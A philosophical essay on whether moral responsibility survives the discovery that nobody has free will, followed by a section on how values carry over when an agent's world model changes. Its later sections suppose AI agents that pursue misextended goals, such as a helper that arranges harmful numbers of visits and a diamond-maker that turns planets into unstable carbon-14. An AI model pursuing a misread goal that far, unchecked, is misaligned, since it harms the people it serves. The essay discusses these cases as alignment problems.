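A judge who learned that there are no witches would have to release the women he had jailed for witchcraft. If he learned that nobody has free will, it would be harder to say what he should do with the thieves he had jailed, because they did steal.

Suppose Tom empties his sister Ruth's savings account and gambles the money away. Ruth resents him, hopes he will regret it, and thinks he deserves to suffer. Suppose also that her idea of free will includes a power that no physical system has. She believes Tom could have left the money alone even if everything up to that moment, including the state of his brain, had been exactly the same, and that the choice was up to him. A random event in his brain could have changed the outcome without making it his choice. Ruth then becomes convinced that Tom's brain is a physical system like any other,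 so he never had this power. She wants to know what is left of his responsibility.

### Whether people believe in such a power

*Determinism* is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including people's decisions. In experiments published in 2007, Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe asked American students about two universes, one in which earlier events completely cause everything and another in which human decisions are the only exception. More than 90 per cent thought the second was more like ours. In one group, 86 per cent said nobody in the deterministic universe could be fully morally responsible. Another group read about a man in that universe who burns his wife and three children to death to be with his secretary, and 72 per cent said he was fully responsible.

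Nichols (2011), in *Experimental philosophy and the problem of free will*, reports that people in several cultures reject determinism about human choices. They tend to think determinism would rule out responsibility when they consider the question in the abstract, but not when they read about a specific, upsetting crime.

Other studies have found that people see less conflict between determinism and blame. In 2005 Eddy Nahmias and colleagues described to participants a computer that uses the laws of nature and the state of the world before a man's birth to predict that he will rob a bank. About three quarters of them said he robbed it of his own free will. In a 2019 study, Ivar Hannikainen, Edouard Machery and colleagues surveyed 5,268 people in 20 countries. Participants tended to hold a wrongdoer responsible even if he could not have acted otherwise or was not the ultimate source of his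 action. But more reflective participants were more likely to think that determinism rules out free will.

These results are better evidence that many people believe in a special power of choice than that blame depends on it. A belief can be almost universal and still matter little. Ruth can find out how much this belief matters to her by imagining that Tom's choice had causes going back before his birth and noticing which of her reactions change. Suppose she is still angry and still wants her money back, but is no longer sure that he ought to suffer.

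### What the discovery leaves in place

Tom knew the money was Ruth's, thought about taking it, and would probably have left it alone if he had cared more about her. His thinking was one of the causes of the theft. All of this is still true after the discovery. "Free will" is therefore a less clear case than temperature or phlogiston, because the ordinary concept combines abilities that people have with a power they lack.

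Ruth could try rewinding to the feelings she had before she formed any theory of a special power, but those feelings may already contain the mistake. McCormick (2022) explains in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will* that Nichols thinks people look for determining causes from childhood onwards, yet find it deeply counterintuitive that their own decisions have such causes. On his account, they assume without justification that they would notice the causes if there were any. If Nichols is right, Ruth has no earlier, error-free stage to return to, just as the aliens with their Hive Queen have none, so she needs a successor.

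The test on Arbital is to imagine someone who had always known the truth. She would surely still be angry with Tom, but it is much less obvious that she would see his suffering as good in itself.

### Two candidate successors

Philosophers who think free will is possible in a deterministic world have proposed several accounts of it. One is *responsiveness to reasons*, the ability to recognise reasons for and against doing something and to act on them. Tom had this ability if, for example, he would have left the money alone after learning that Ruth needed it for an operation.

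Another candidate is acting from motives one endorses. Vargas (2006), in *On the Importance of History for Responsible Agency*, finds this idea in Harry Frankfurt's early work, which compares two drug addicts. On a simple version of the theory, the unwilling addict is not responsible for taking the drug because she doesn't want to act on her craving, while the willing addict is responsible because he wants to be moved by his.

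| Part of responsibility | Responsiveness to reasons | Endorsed motives |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Tom ignored reasons he was able to follow | The theft shows what Tom stands for |
| Regret | He can regret ignoring those reasons | He can regret having endorsed such a motive |
| Deliberation | Weighing reasons affects what he does | Deciding which motives to endorse affects what he does |
| Deserved suffering | Not clearly supported | Not clearly supported |

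The two candidates give different results for some thieves. Suppose Tom was ashamed of his urge to gamble and could have resisted it, but gave in. He was responsive to reasons but did not endorse the motive he acted on. Most people would blame him, which favours responsiveness. Suppose instead that he was a willing addict whose craving would have overpowered any reason. He then endorsed his motive but was not responsive to reasons, and people may be less sure whether to blame him.

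In this simple form, both candidates leave out how a person came to be the way he is. Vargas imagines Octavio, a perfect gentleman who whistles at a woman in the street because a neurosurgeon has just implanted both the desire to whistle and the desire to act on it. Octavio endorses his motive, yet Vargas expects most people to excuse him. A drunk driver is the opposite case. He may be unable to respond to reasons when he crashes, but people hold him responsible because he could respond to them when he started drinking. Vargas concludes that a person's history sometimes matters to responsibility, but less often than people might think.

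The last row of the table concerns *basic desert*. A person deserves to suffer in this sense if he deserves it just because he knowingly did wrong, whether or not his suffering does any good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), sceptics who doubt that anyone is responsible typically have this kind of desert in mind. Some philosophers think that a person who responds to reasons can deserve blame even in this sense. But if Ruth thought Tom deserved to suffer because he had a special power of choice, his ability to respond to reasons doesn't replace the premise she has lost.

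### Vargas's revision

In the 2006 paper, Vargas accepts that ordinary thinking about responsibility conflicts with determinism, but denies that people must therefore give up responsibility. He would change the concept so that it fits a scientifically plausible picture of the world and justifies a large share of the attitudes and practices that people associate with responsibility, such as resentment, gratitude, praise and blame. If someone insists that the result is only "responsibility\*", he replies that we can still use it to determine when we may treat people as responsible.

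Vargas (2013) develops this into a full theory in *Building Better Beings*. He argues that no account can give people everything they want from free will, but that blame is justified because it helps people learn to notice moral considerations and act on them. If Ruth confronts Tom, he may learn to think about her before he acts, and others in the family may learn from it too.

If people would go on resenting thieves anyway, the justification may be unnecessary. P.F. Strawson thought that nobody could choose to abandon resentment and similar attitudes altogether. Vargas answers with the example of Dave, who can't help feeling jealous when his wife sees her male friends, but can reasonably ask whether he should act on the feeling. Tamler Sommers, reviewing *Building Better Beings* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that Strawson allowed people to criticise particular expressions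 of an attitude and denied only that they could reject the whole framework. This is a fair defence of Strawson, but Vargas's example still shows that the inevitability of a feeling doesn't settle what anyone should do about it.

In the review, Sommers also asks why responsibility should be like water and marriage rather than like phlogiston and witches. Vargas compares it with morality, which a believer in divine commands can revise instead of giving up when he loses his faith. Sommers thinks this shows that revision is possible, but not that it is better than elimination. Vargas has since explained that he meant the first half of his book to show only that revision is possible, and that in the second half he argues for preferring it by showing how well the revised practices work.

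The revision therefore depends on facts that could change. Vargas says the justification is "not a warrant in perpetuity". If blame stopped making people more sensitive to moral considerations, perhaps because society had changed, he would lose his main reason for keeping it.

Another objection, from the philosopher John Doris, is that if people deserve punishment because it improves them, the most incorrigible criminals would deserve the least. Vargas replies that the benefits justify the general rules, not each application of them. Similarly, an umpire calls a player out because of the rules of baseball, even if the game would be more enjoyable with the player still in. On this view, Tom deserves blame under rules that are worth having. This is a kind of desert, but not basic desert, because the rules are worth having only for what they achieve.

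### Whether the term refers

Nichols thinks Vargas and the philosophers who deny free will can both be right. On his view, "free will" is ambiguous in the way that some experiments suggest words for kinds are. When Galen Strawson says free will does not exist, he uses the term for whatever fits a certain description, and nothing fits it. When Vargas says free will is not what people thought, he uses the term for something people have been talking about all along, despite their mistakes about it. Neither use is incorrect, so people can choose between them for practical reasons.

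Caruso (2015), in *Free Will Eliminativism*, accepts much of this for the sake of argument but thinks the term "free will" refers to nothing on either use. The causal theory of reference requires something that people first applied the term to, and they could point at a whale but not at free will. Caruso thinks the best candidate is the experience of acting freely, and that this is an experience of the special power.

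Caruso asks us to imagine people who respond to reasons but never feel that they act freely. Acting might feel to them like using a Ouija board, where people's hands spell out words that seem to come from somewhere else. He doubts that such people would have introduced the term "free will". He also thinks that responsiveness to reasons is too narrow to capture how pre-scientific people saw themselves. Practices of blame vary too much to fix the term's reference either, since people in some honour cultures retaliate against an offender's relatives who took no part in the offence.

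Caruso's thought experiment shows that the feeling may have prompted people to introduce the term "free will", but it doesn't show what the term refers to. People might never have talked about heat if they had never felt warm, but "heat" doesn't refer to the feeling of warmth. If "free will" did refer to the feeling, it would refer to something real, because people do have the feeling. If it referred to the cause of the feeling, presumably some process in the brain, that would also be real. The term is empty only if it is supposed to refer to what the feeling *seems* to reveal, and in that case a description again determines its reference.

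McCormick similarly objects that Caruso's argument relies on a description, which the causal theory was supposed to do without. McCormick adds that if a first attempt to name something fails, people can try again. They could start using "free will" for a similar kind of agency that does exist, as long as they admit they are changing the subject. This would save the term, but Ruth would still have to ask whether she cares about the new subject as she cared about the old one.

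### What a revised concept needs

*Anchoring a Revisionist Account of Moral Responsibility* (McCormick 2013) distinguishes two problems for Vargas. One, the *reference-anchoring problem*, is to show that his revised concept is still a concept of responsibility. Michael McKenna doubts that it could be, because responsibility, unlike water, may have no nature to discover beyond people's concept of it. Derk Pereboom asks whether the revised concept is close enough to the old one to play enough of the same role.

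McCormick thinks Vargas can solve this problem because Vargas starts from the concept's role, which is to regulate judgements about who deserves praise and blame. If the revision changes what the word refers to, Vargas can call the result a replacement and argue that the label matters little. This answer is convincing for most of blame. It is less convincing for desert, because the role McCormick describes includes guiding judgements about what people *deserve*, and a concept that no longer supports basic desert fills only part of that role.

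McCormick considers the *normativity-anchoring problem* more serious. This is the problem of showing that people ought to use the revised concept. People value being sensitive to moral considerations, but that doesn't show that this sensitivity is valuable or, even if it is, that people should keep every practice that promotes it. Pereboom thinks admonition and encouragement could teach people right from wrong without blame. Vargas can't simply appeal to intuition here, because he motivates his project by doubting that intuitions about responsibility are reliable.

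McCormick concludes that Vargas would have to show that praise and blame are the *only* way to promote the sensitivity he values. This requirement is too strict, since a practice can be justified if it works better than the alternatives. McCormick doubts that blame would meet even this weaker standard, given the anger and harm it involves. Whether it would depends on how people respond to blame and to calmer methods, which philosophers can't settle by analysing the concept.

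Even if blame turned out to be the best way to improve Tom, Ruth would have a further difficulty. She didn't hold him responsible in order to improve him, so a good reason to go on blaming him may have little to do with what she valued in doing so.

### The witch and the tribunal

McCormick's 2022 paper argues that practical reasons favour keeping the concept of free will. It begins with a case where practical reasons favour giving a concept up. Anne is a village healer at the time of the witch trials. A scholar who wants to learn about her remedies uses "witch" to mean someone with her kind of knowledge, so it is true when he says that she is a witch. Her friend uses the word to mean someone who has made a pact with the devil, so it is also true when the friend says that there are no witches. But the scholar's statement could get Anne killed, and he can learn about her remedies without the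 word, so he should stop using it.

McCormick thinks free will is different because wrongdoing has victims. In the example, an autocrat named Vlad is on trial for ordering attacks on civilians. Yulia lost her only child in an air strike and was assaulted by Vlad's soldiers. She tells the tribunal that he acted freely and is to blame. His lawyers answer that nobody has the kind of freedom that would make them deserve punishment in the basic sense. On Nichols's view, what both sides say may be true, but that doesn't settle what the tribunal should do.

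McCormick thinks the tribunal should side with Yulia even if the lawyers are right about basic desert. Wronging a person implies that she doesn't matter much, and failing to hold the wrongdoer responsible can confirm the insult. McCormick sees no good way to explain to Yulia why Vlad should go unpunished.

This is a powerful reason for the tribunal to establish what Vlad did, condemn it publicly and take Yulia's side, none of which requires a special power of choice. It is a weaker reason to make him suffer, because Yulia's worth does not obviously depend on his pain. The tribunal would not have to let him go, however. Pereboom and Caruso defend a quarantine model, on which a society may confine dangerous offenders in self-defence, much as it may confine people with a serious infection. The model works less well if Vlad becomes old and harmless, since society then has nothing to defend against.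 The tribunal might still want to imprison him as a warning to other autocrats.

The tribunal's own vocabulary could also mislead it. If it says that Vlad acted freely because he responded to reasons, and infers that he deserves to suffer, it has used the revised concept in the premise and the old one in the conclusion. The scholar's use of "witch" was similarly dangerous because his neighbours would have drawn the old conclusions from it.

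### How much of desert survives

The revised concept of responsibility lets Ruth tell Tom that he wronged her, ask for the money back and refuse to trust him with her bank card. She can expect him to be sorry, and he can use his regret to decide how to behave next time. A court can fine him to discourage other thieves. All of this is compatible with Tom having had no special power.

Now suppose that Tom is alone on an island that he will never leave. He can't hurt anyone, and nobody will ever learn what happens to him. Suppose also that Ruth could press a button to make him suffer, without affecting anyone else or his character. Under the revised concept, she would have no reason to press it, though she might have one under basic desert. Someone who adopts Vargas's successor concept and someone who believes in the old power could therefore agree on all the facts about Tom's brain and still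 disagree about what to do.

Desert also limits punishment. Most people think it is wrong to imprison an innocent man, even to deter crime, or to imprison Tom for life for taking a modest sum. Ruth can keep these limits without believing in the special power. Responsiveness to reasons helps explain why a court should treat Tom differently from someone who took the money while delirious, and fairness or compassion can explain why Tom's sentence should not be excessive.

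But losing basic desert makes deterrence harder to defend. Critics of Vargas object that it is wrong to treat a person merely as a means, and a judge who imprisons Tom to frighten other thieves seems to do that. A believer in basic desert can answer that Tom deserves to be punished. A judge who rejects basic desert can instead say that the law gave Tom fair warning and that he was able to respond to it. This is a good reply, though a critic might say that, given the state of his brain, Tom was never going to respond to the warning.

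Whether Ruth has rescued her value depends on which of these things she wanted. If she wanted Tom to admit what he had done, repay her and become someone she could trust, the rescue is successful. If she also wanted him to suffer because he deserved it, the rescue is partial. The revised concept might still pass Joyce's translation test, since people would use it to sort thieves from the innocent much as they do now, but she would still have lost part of what she valued. If his deserved suffering was all she cared about, blame that teaches and deters is a replacement, and she has no reason to value it as she valued the original.

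A judge who accepted the revised concept would have to make the same distinction when sentencing Tom. If the judge had planned to give Tom one year in prison to deter other thieves and a second year only because Tom deserved to suffer, the judge should drop the second year.

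## Checking whether the rescue kept what mattered

The judge could see what he lost by revising his concept of responsibility, because the revised concept implied a different conclusion from the old one about a sentence he was about to pass. Most rescues are harder to check, because someone who has settled on the wrong successor may feel no loss. She needs to know which of her old preferences the rescue is certain to keep, and she needs a way to test the rest.

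### What a rescue guarantees

A translation map guarantees that an agent keeps its preferences between states matched with certainty. If the map φ matches the new states s and t with the old states a and b, respectively, the agent's new values for s and t are U(a) and U(b), so it prefers s to t exactly when it used to prefer a to b. The same is true of gambles between matched states, because their expected values depend only on these numbers and the probabilities. A woman who preferred warm summers to cold winters, and who has matched each with its physical description, will still prefer the summers.

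But this guarantee only helps if the matches are right, and they can be wrong even when the two models have exactly the same structure. De Blanc requires the map between such models to preserve their structure, but sometimes more than one map does. Take the woman who cares whether her father thought of her in his last moments. Suppose her old and new models each contain two permanent states, one in which he did and one in which he didn't, and that nothing she could observe differs between them. A map that swaps the two states would reproduce every prediction but make her glad that he hadn't thought of her.

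When two models are only nearly alike, de Blanc's requirement that the map nearly preserve their structure is an aim, not a theorem. In *What's a good ontology?*, srconstantin (2015) reads him as saying that small changes in an ontology should yield nearly matching utility functions, and adds that researchers still have much to learn about when a model's answers stay the same as its variables change. In de Blanc's corridor example, adding one square gave an agent a preference it had never had. The theorem about natural latents offers a firmer guarantee, but it covers only the concept, not what people valued about it.

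### Cases the guarantee does not cover

Some new states match nothing in the old model. A simple dualist believes that a soul does a person's thinking and feeling, and that the body only carries out its orders. In her model, an injury can stop her husband's hand from moving but can't change whom he loves. Then a brain injury makes him cruel. She could treat him as the same gentle soul in a damaged body, and stay loyal. Or she could treat him as a man who has become cruel, and leave. She knows from her old values how to respond to either husband, but she can't work out from them which one she has.

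In other cases, the old model contains a difference that the new one lacks. Suppose a woman values her friend's arrival on Mars at 100 if he flies there and at 0 if a machine destroys him and builds a perfect copy there. If her new model describes only how matter is arranged now, the two arrivals are the same state, so she has to give them the same value and give up her old ranking.

She could keep the ranking by adopting a model that also records how the traveller got there, but she would still have to work out whether that distinction was worth keeping.

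### Three checks and how they mislead

One way to check a rescue is to see whether the person's familiar judgements mostly stay the same. According to Arbital, a successful rescue should add up to "moral normality". If someone's rescue of fairness implied that she should cheat her neighbours, she would have good reason to distrust it, because learning what minds are made of shouldn't change her view of cheating.

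This check can mislead because familiar judgements can be bad ones. An ancient Greek who admired a glorious death in battle might have found that modern values failed it. If modern people are right about war, the check would have led him to reject an improvement. Our judgements are as familiar to us as his were to him, so their familiarity is not much evidence that they are better.

A more careful version of the check requires a reason whenever a judgement changes. When the believer in caloric stops thinking that fires add nothing of value, she can point to the factual mistake behind her old view. A change that nobody can trace to a corrected mistake is more suspicious. This helps with caloric, but it might not have helped the Greek. If his admiration for death in battle didn't rest on a factual mistake, following the careful version would also have led him to keep it.

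People also disagree about how many familiar judgements need to survive. *Value systematization*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes a trade-off between simplifying one's values and preserving existing ones, which he calls conservatism. Utilitarians, who care mainly about maximising welfare, accept many conclusions that other people find repugnant in return for a simple theory. Ngo's milder example is that many Westerners have come to judge actions mainly by the harm they do, and are much less likely than others to condemn eating a dead person who had consented to it. Someone who cares a lot about simplicity will accept this change for the sake of clearer values, while someone who cares more about preserving existing values may think something has gone wrong.

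Another check is whether the rescue would seem obvious to someone raised with the new facts, as a good one should. But the answer also depends on what else she was taught. Two families could teach their children the same physics, while one taught them to value heat as temperature and the other taught them to value it as energy. Each child would find her own family's choice obvious.

This check can also miss a loss. A girl who has always believed that death is final may find it obvious that a long life is enough. Her grandmother once hoped to see her dead husband again but no longer does. The girl's contentment doesn't show that her grandmother has lost nothing, because the girl never had that hope.

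The remaining check is to translate a state into the other model and back, and see whether the original returns. This detects a map that merges distinct states, and it requires no judgement about values. But it can't detect a map that swaps states. If "he thought of me" is translated into "he didn't" and then back, the check passes even though the daughter's value has been reversed.

The result also depends on where the translation starts. The surgical robot's map translated the new state "awake but paralysed" mostly as "asleep". Suppose, for simplicity, that it always does. If the robot starts from its old states, "awake" and "asleep", both come back unchanged. The robot finds that "awake but paralysed" comes back as "asleep" only if it starts from that new state.

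Testing in both directions would reveal the problem but also raise many false alarms. If the new model records the colour of the patient's blanket, that detail will disappear in translation too. The robot would still need to know that the patient cares about being awake and not about the blanket.

### Small differences under strong pursuit

A rescue can pass every check on familiar cases and still be badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose a woman loves visits from friends and has never had more than ten in a year. On one account of her value, x visits are worth x. On another, they are worth x − x²/1000, so each visit is worth slightly less than the one before.

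| Visits in a year | x | x − x²/1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 500 | 500 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | −2,000 |

For up to ten visits, the two accounts never differ by more than 0.1, and they rank every number of visits in the same order. Her choices between gambles could in principle distinguish them, but the difference is very small. An even chance of ten visits or none is worth the same as five certain visits on the first account and about 4.97 on the second, and she can only be offered whole visits.

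On the second account, the value of visits peaks at 500 a year, more than one a day, and turns negative beyond 1,000. Suppose a helper adopts the first account and can arrange 2,000 visits a year. It will arrange all of them, more than five a day. If the second account is correct, she would have been far better off with no visits. A helper that could arrange only 20 visits would have misjudged their value by just 0.4.

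She can protect herself by having the helper increase the visits gradually and ask her each time whether she wants more. By 500 visits, she should notice that another adds nothing. This works only while someone still judges by her original value. An agent that had rewritten its own values to fit the first account would notice nothing wrong, because on that account the two-thousandth visit is as good as the first.

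In Filan's (2022) interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, an AI researcher, worries about a similar gap. He cites Nate Soares's suggestion that at some point it will become much easier to extend an AI system's abilities to new situations than to extend its values. The helper has this problem on a small scale, since it learns to arrange more visits without learning what they are for.

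### The diamond-making agent

Arbital's diamond-making agent was supposed to avoid difficulties about what people really want. Its goal seems precisely defined, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. In one version, the agent's model represents each carbon atom as a 6 followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it, and the agent counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

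Designers who knew only atomic physics could have tested this agent on every jewel and lump of coal they owned, and it would have passed. After seeing the evidence for nuclear physics, it would still have turned to diamonds in an imaginary outer universe. Arbital points out that an agent unable to believe in a universe made of quarks acts exactly like one that believes in such a universe but thinks everything in it equally worthless. The designers therefore couldn't have told from the agent's behaviour whether its beliefs or its values were at fault.

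Suppose the designers repair the agent by redefining a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. This definition includes carbon-14, which hardly matters in ordinary objects, because even in living things only about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14. But an agent that wanted to turn whole planets into diamond might discover an easy way to make carbon-14 from nitrogen. Including carbon-14 would then affect nearly everything it built. If the designers wanted diamonds that last, they would be disappointed, because half of any quantity of carbon-14 decays back into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.

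Arbital recommends that an agent faced with such an ambiguity ask its programmers rather than maximise a mixture of the possible meanings, especially if those meanings call for different strategies. But the agent must first find its programmers in the new model. If it had identified them as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it has the same problem identifying them as it had identifying the diamonds.

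A commenter on the page thinks this difficulty comes from the artificial example, in which somebody writes a definition of diamond into one specific model, and that whatever process first taught the agent what a programmer is could teach it again under the new physics. This reply works well for the problem of finding the programmers, since people learn who their friends are from experience and still recognize them after learning new physics. It works less well for carbon-14, because an agent that had learned about diamonds from ordinary examples would have seen none that showed whether carbon-14 counts.

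### Whether real values always survive

The online debate about the child and his missing cake began with Ngo's claim that many human values may be hard to keep once people understand them deeply. His example is someone who thinks betting is bad and then learns that every decision under uncertainty is a kind of bet. She can't avoid betting in this sense and has no obvious reason to want to. Ngo suspects that values often have this weakness because they grew out of rules of thumb, which tend to rest on messy concepts. People used these rules to satisfy inborn drives that evolved because they helped their ancestors reproduce.

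Ngo thinks happiness may be another example. If happiness is closely tied to the brain's signal that things have gone better than expected, and the brain uses that signal to adjust future behaviour, then someone who deliberately produced happiness in herself would interfere with her own learning. More radically, he suggests that happiness might not make much sense as a concept to anyone who fully understood minds.

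Other participants were unconvinced. One observed that buying groceries is plainly different from betting, which involves high risks and high rewards. This seems right, because the person who disapproved of betting was worried about gamblers losing their savings, and that worry still makes sense even if a theory classifies shopping as a bet. Another said that happiness, unlike the Tooth Fairy, belongs in useful models of human beings. A future decision-maker could use models that left happiness out, but this participant would regard that as a failure to respect how people want to be understood.

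Thane Ruthenis, another participant, replied more generally that changes of ontology do not harm values at all. Someone who values faith in God and then stops believing may value faith for its own sake, in which case she will refuse to give it up. She may really have valued something that went along with it, such as a sense of purpose, which she can now pursue directly. Or she may never have valued faith itself, but wanted an accurate picture of the world and thought God was part of it. Ruthenis then suggested that "values" might be defined as whatever survives such changes.

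The claim is true on that definition, but it doesn't reassure anyone facing a discovery. Someone could similarly define a real friend as one who never leaves, but that wouldn't mean that any of her friends will stay. If a person stopped caring about happiness after learning neuroscience, Ruthenis could say that happiness had never been one of her real values, so no possible case would count against the claim.

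The claim would be more informative if we could identify people's real values before the discovery. *Broad picture of human values* proposes that although people's preferences are messy and unstable, and differ between the ages of twenty and fifty, underneath them people approximately maximise a specific utility function that stays the same across lifetimes and cultures. If psychologists could measure this function in believers and again after some of them had lost their faith, they could test whether it had changed. Without such a measurement, anyone can explain a change of values afterwards by saying that the real ones were different all along.

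It can be hard to tell whether someone has changed her values or learned what they already were. A related discussion considers a woman who wants a particular gear in a machine to keep turning, and later realises that she would be just as happy with a replacement that drove the piston. One participant said the woman had changed from valuing a physical object to valuing its function. Another said the woman had only learned what she valued, and compared a different version of the story to sending money to a friend after correcting the account number. The comparison is good if the woman had always wanted the piston to move. But if she had never considered replacing the gear, there may be no fact about whether she had valued the gear itself or its function.

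People might also reject their underlying values. A participant asked Ruthenis to imagine discovering that all your actions had unconsciously aimed at killing everyone, and that you had nearly succeeded. Most people would try to stop themselves. Ruthenis replied that stopping would then be a mistake by their own values, caused by bad habits they had picked up. That is consistent, but it makes "real values" a poor guide to what a rescue should keep, because a person who tried to prevent the catastrophe would be acting on the values she cares about, even if something else had driven her earlier actions.

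### Whether new cases have a correct answer

All three checks would be more useful if there were a correct way to extend an old value to new cases, because people could then treat a failed check as evidence of a mistake. In the interview with Filan, Armstrong says that whether there is a correct way depends on the case. If someone paints a car a slightly different colour, there is one trivial way to extend the concept, and it is still a car. After an extreme change of ontology, it may be quite unclear how to extend the concept.

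In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), Ngo asks whether people's values would converge as their ontologies improved. He imagines an egoist who cares only about her own pleasure and then accepts Parfit's argument that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. She no longer has a single future self to care about, so she begins to care about people who are partly her. This brings her somewhat closer to a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's pleasure.

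His other example goes the opposite way. Two people who both refuse to coerce anyone come to think of themselves as collections of parts that want different things. They have to decide whether it is coercion when their conscience uses guilt to control the other parts. One decides that the rule against coercion protects only other people and goes on forcing himself to do his duty. The other decides that inner coercion is also bad and gives his conscience less power. Ngo doubts that either answer is the only reasonable one.

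As Ngo notes, measuring convergence requires a standard for which translations are reasonable, since a person could always pretend to have her old ontology and carry on as before. People's ideas of what is reasonable may also change as they learn more. Even if everyone's values converged, this wouldn't prove that they had kept what mattered, because people might all have settled on the value that was easiest to state in the new vocabulary.

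*Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog essay, describes a case that its writer could not resolve. A programmer who thinks in Newtonian terms gives a powerful AI system the rule that only people who exist now matter morally, and then dies. Later, people settle distant galaxies, and the AI system learns that relativity has no single "now" for the whole universe. It has at least six options:

- Use whatever "now" means for something moving as it does.
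- Pick one standard frame of reference and use it everywhere.
- Count only people whose births a light signal could already have reported to it.
- Count everyone except people whose births it could still influence.
- Decide that the time of a person's birth never mattered.
- Work out what the programmer would have wanted after giving up the rule.

The first option is probably the closest to what the programmer had in mind, but its results are bizarre. The Earth's rotation alone could shift "now" in a galaxy 2.5 million light years away back and forth by nearly eight years every day, so people there could start and stop mattering between morning and evening. The successor closest to the original concept can therefore be among the worst. The writer says only that all six options seem somewhat counterintuitive, not that any of them is wrong.

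An agent may not need an answer for every case. In a debate about whether software could learn to extend human concepts from easy examples, one participant suggested that it could label some cases "ambiguous" and avoid them. If a system guarding a diamond can keep the vault locked, it needn't decide whether the diamond would still be the same one after being taken apart and reassembled. Someone who is unsure whether the machine on Mars would kill her can take a spaceship instead. But the AI system with the Newtonian rule can't avoid the question if it must decide whether to send a probe to a distant galaxy, since doing nothing is also a decision about the people there.

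Recognising which cases to avoid can also be hard. The researchers who began that debate imagine a robot surgeon that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth, even though moving or rotating a dog does it no harm and a mirror-image diamond is as good as the original. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would examine the dog after the operation, find every organ in good order, and have no reason to call the case ambiguous.
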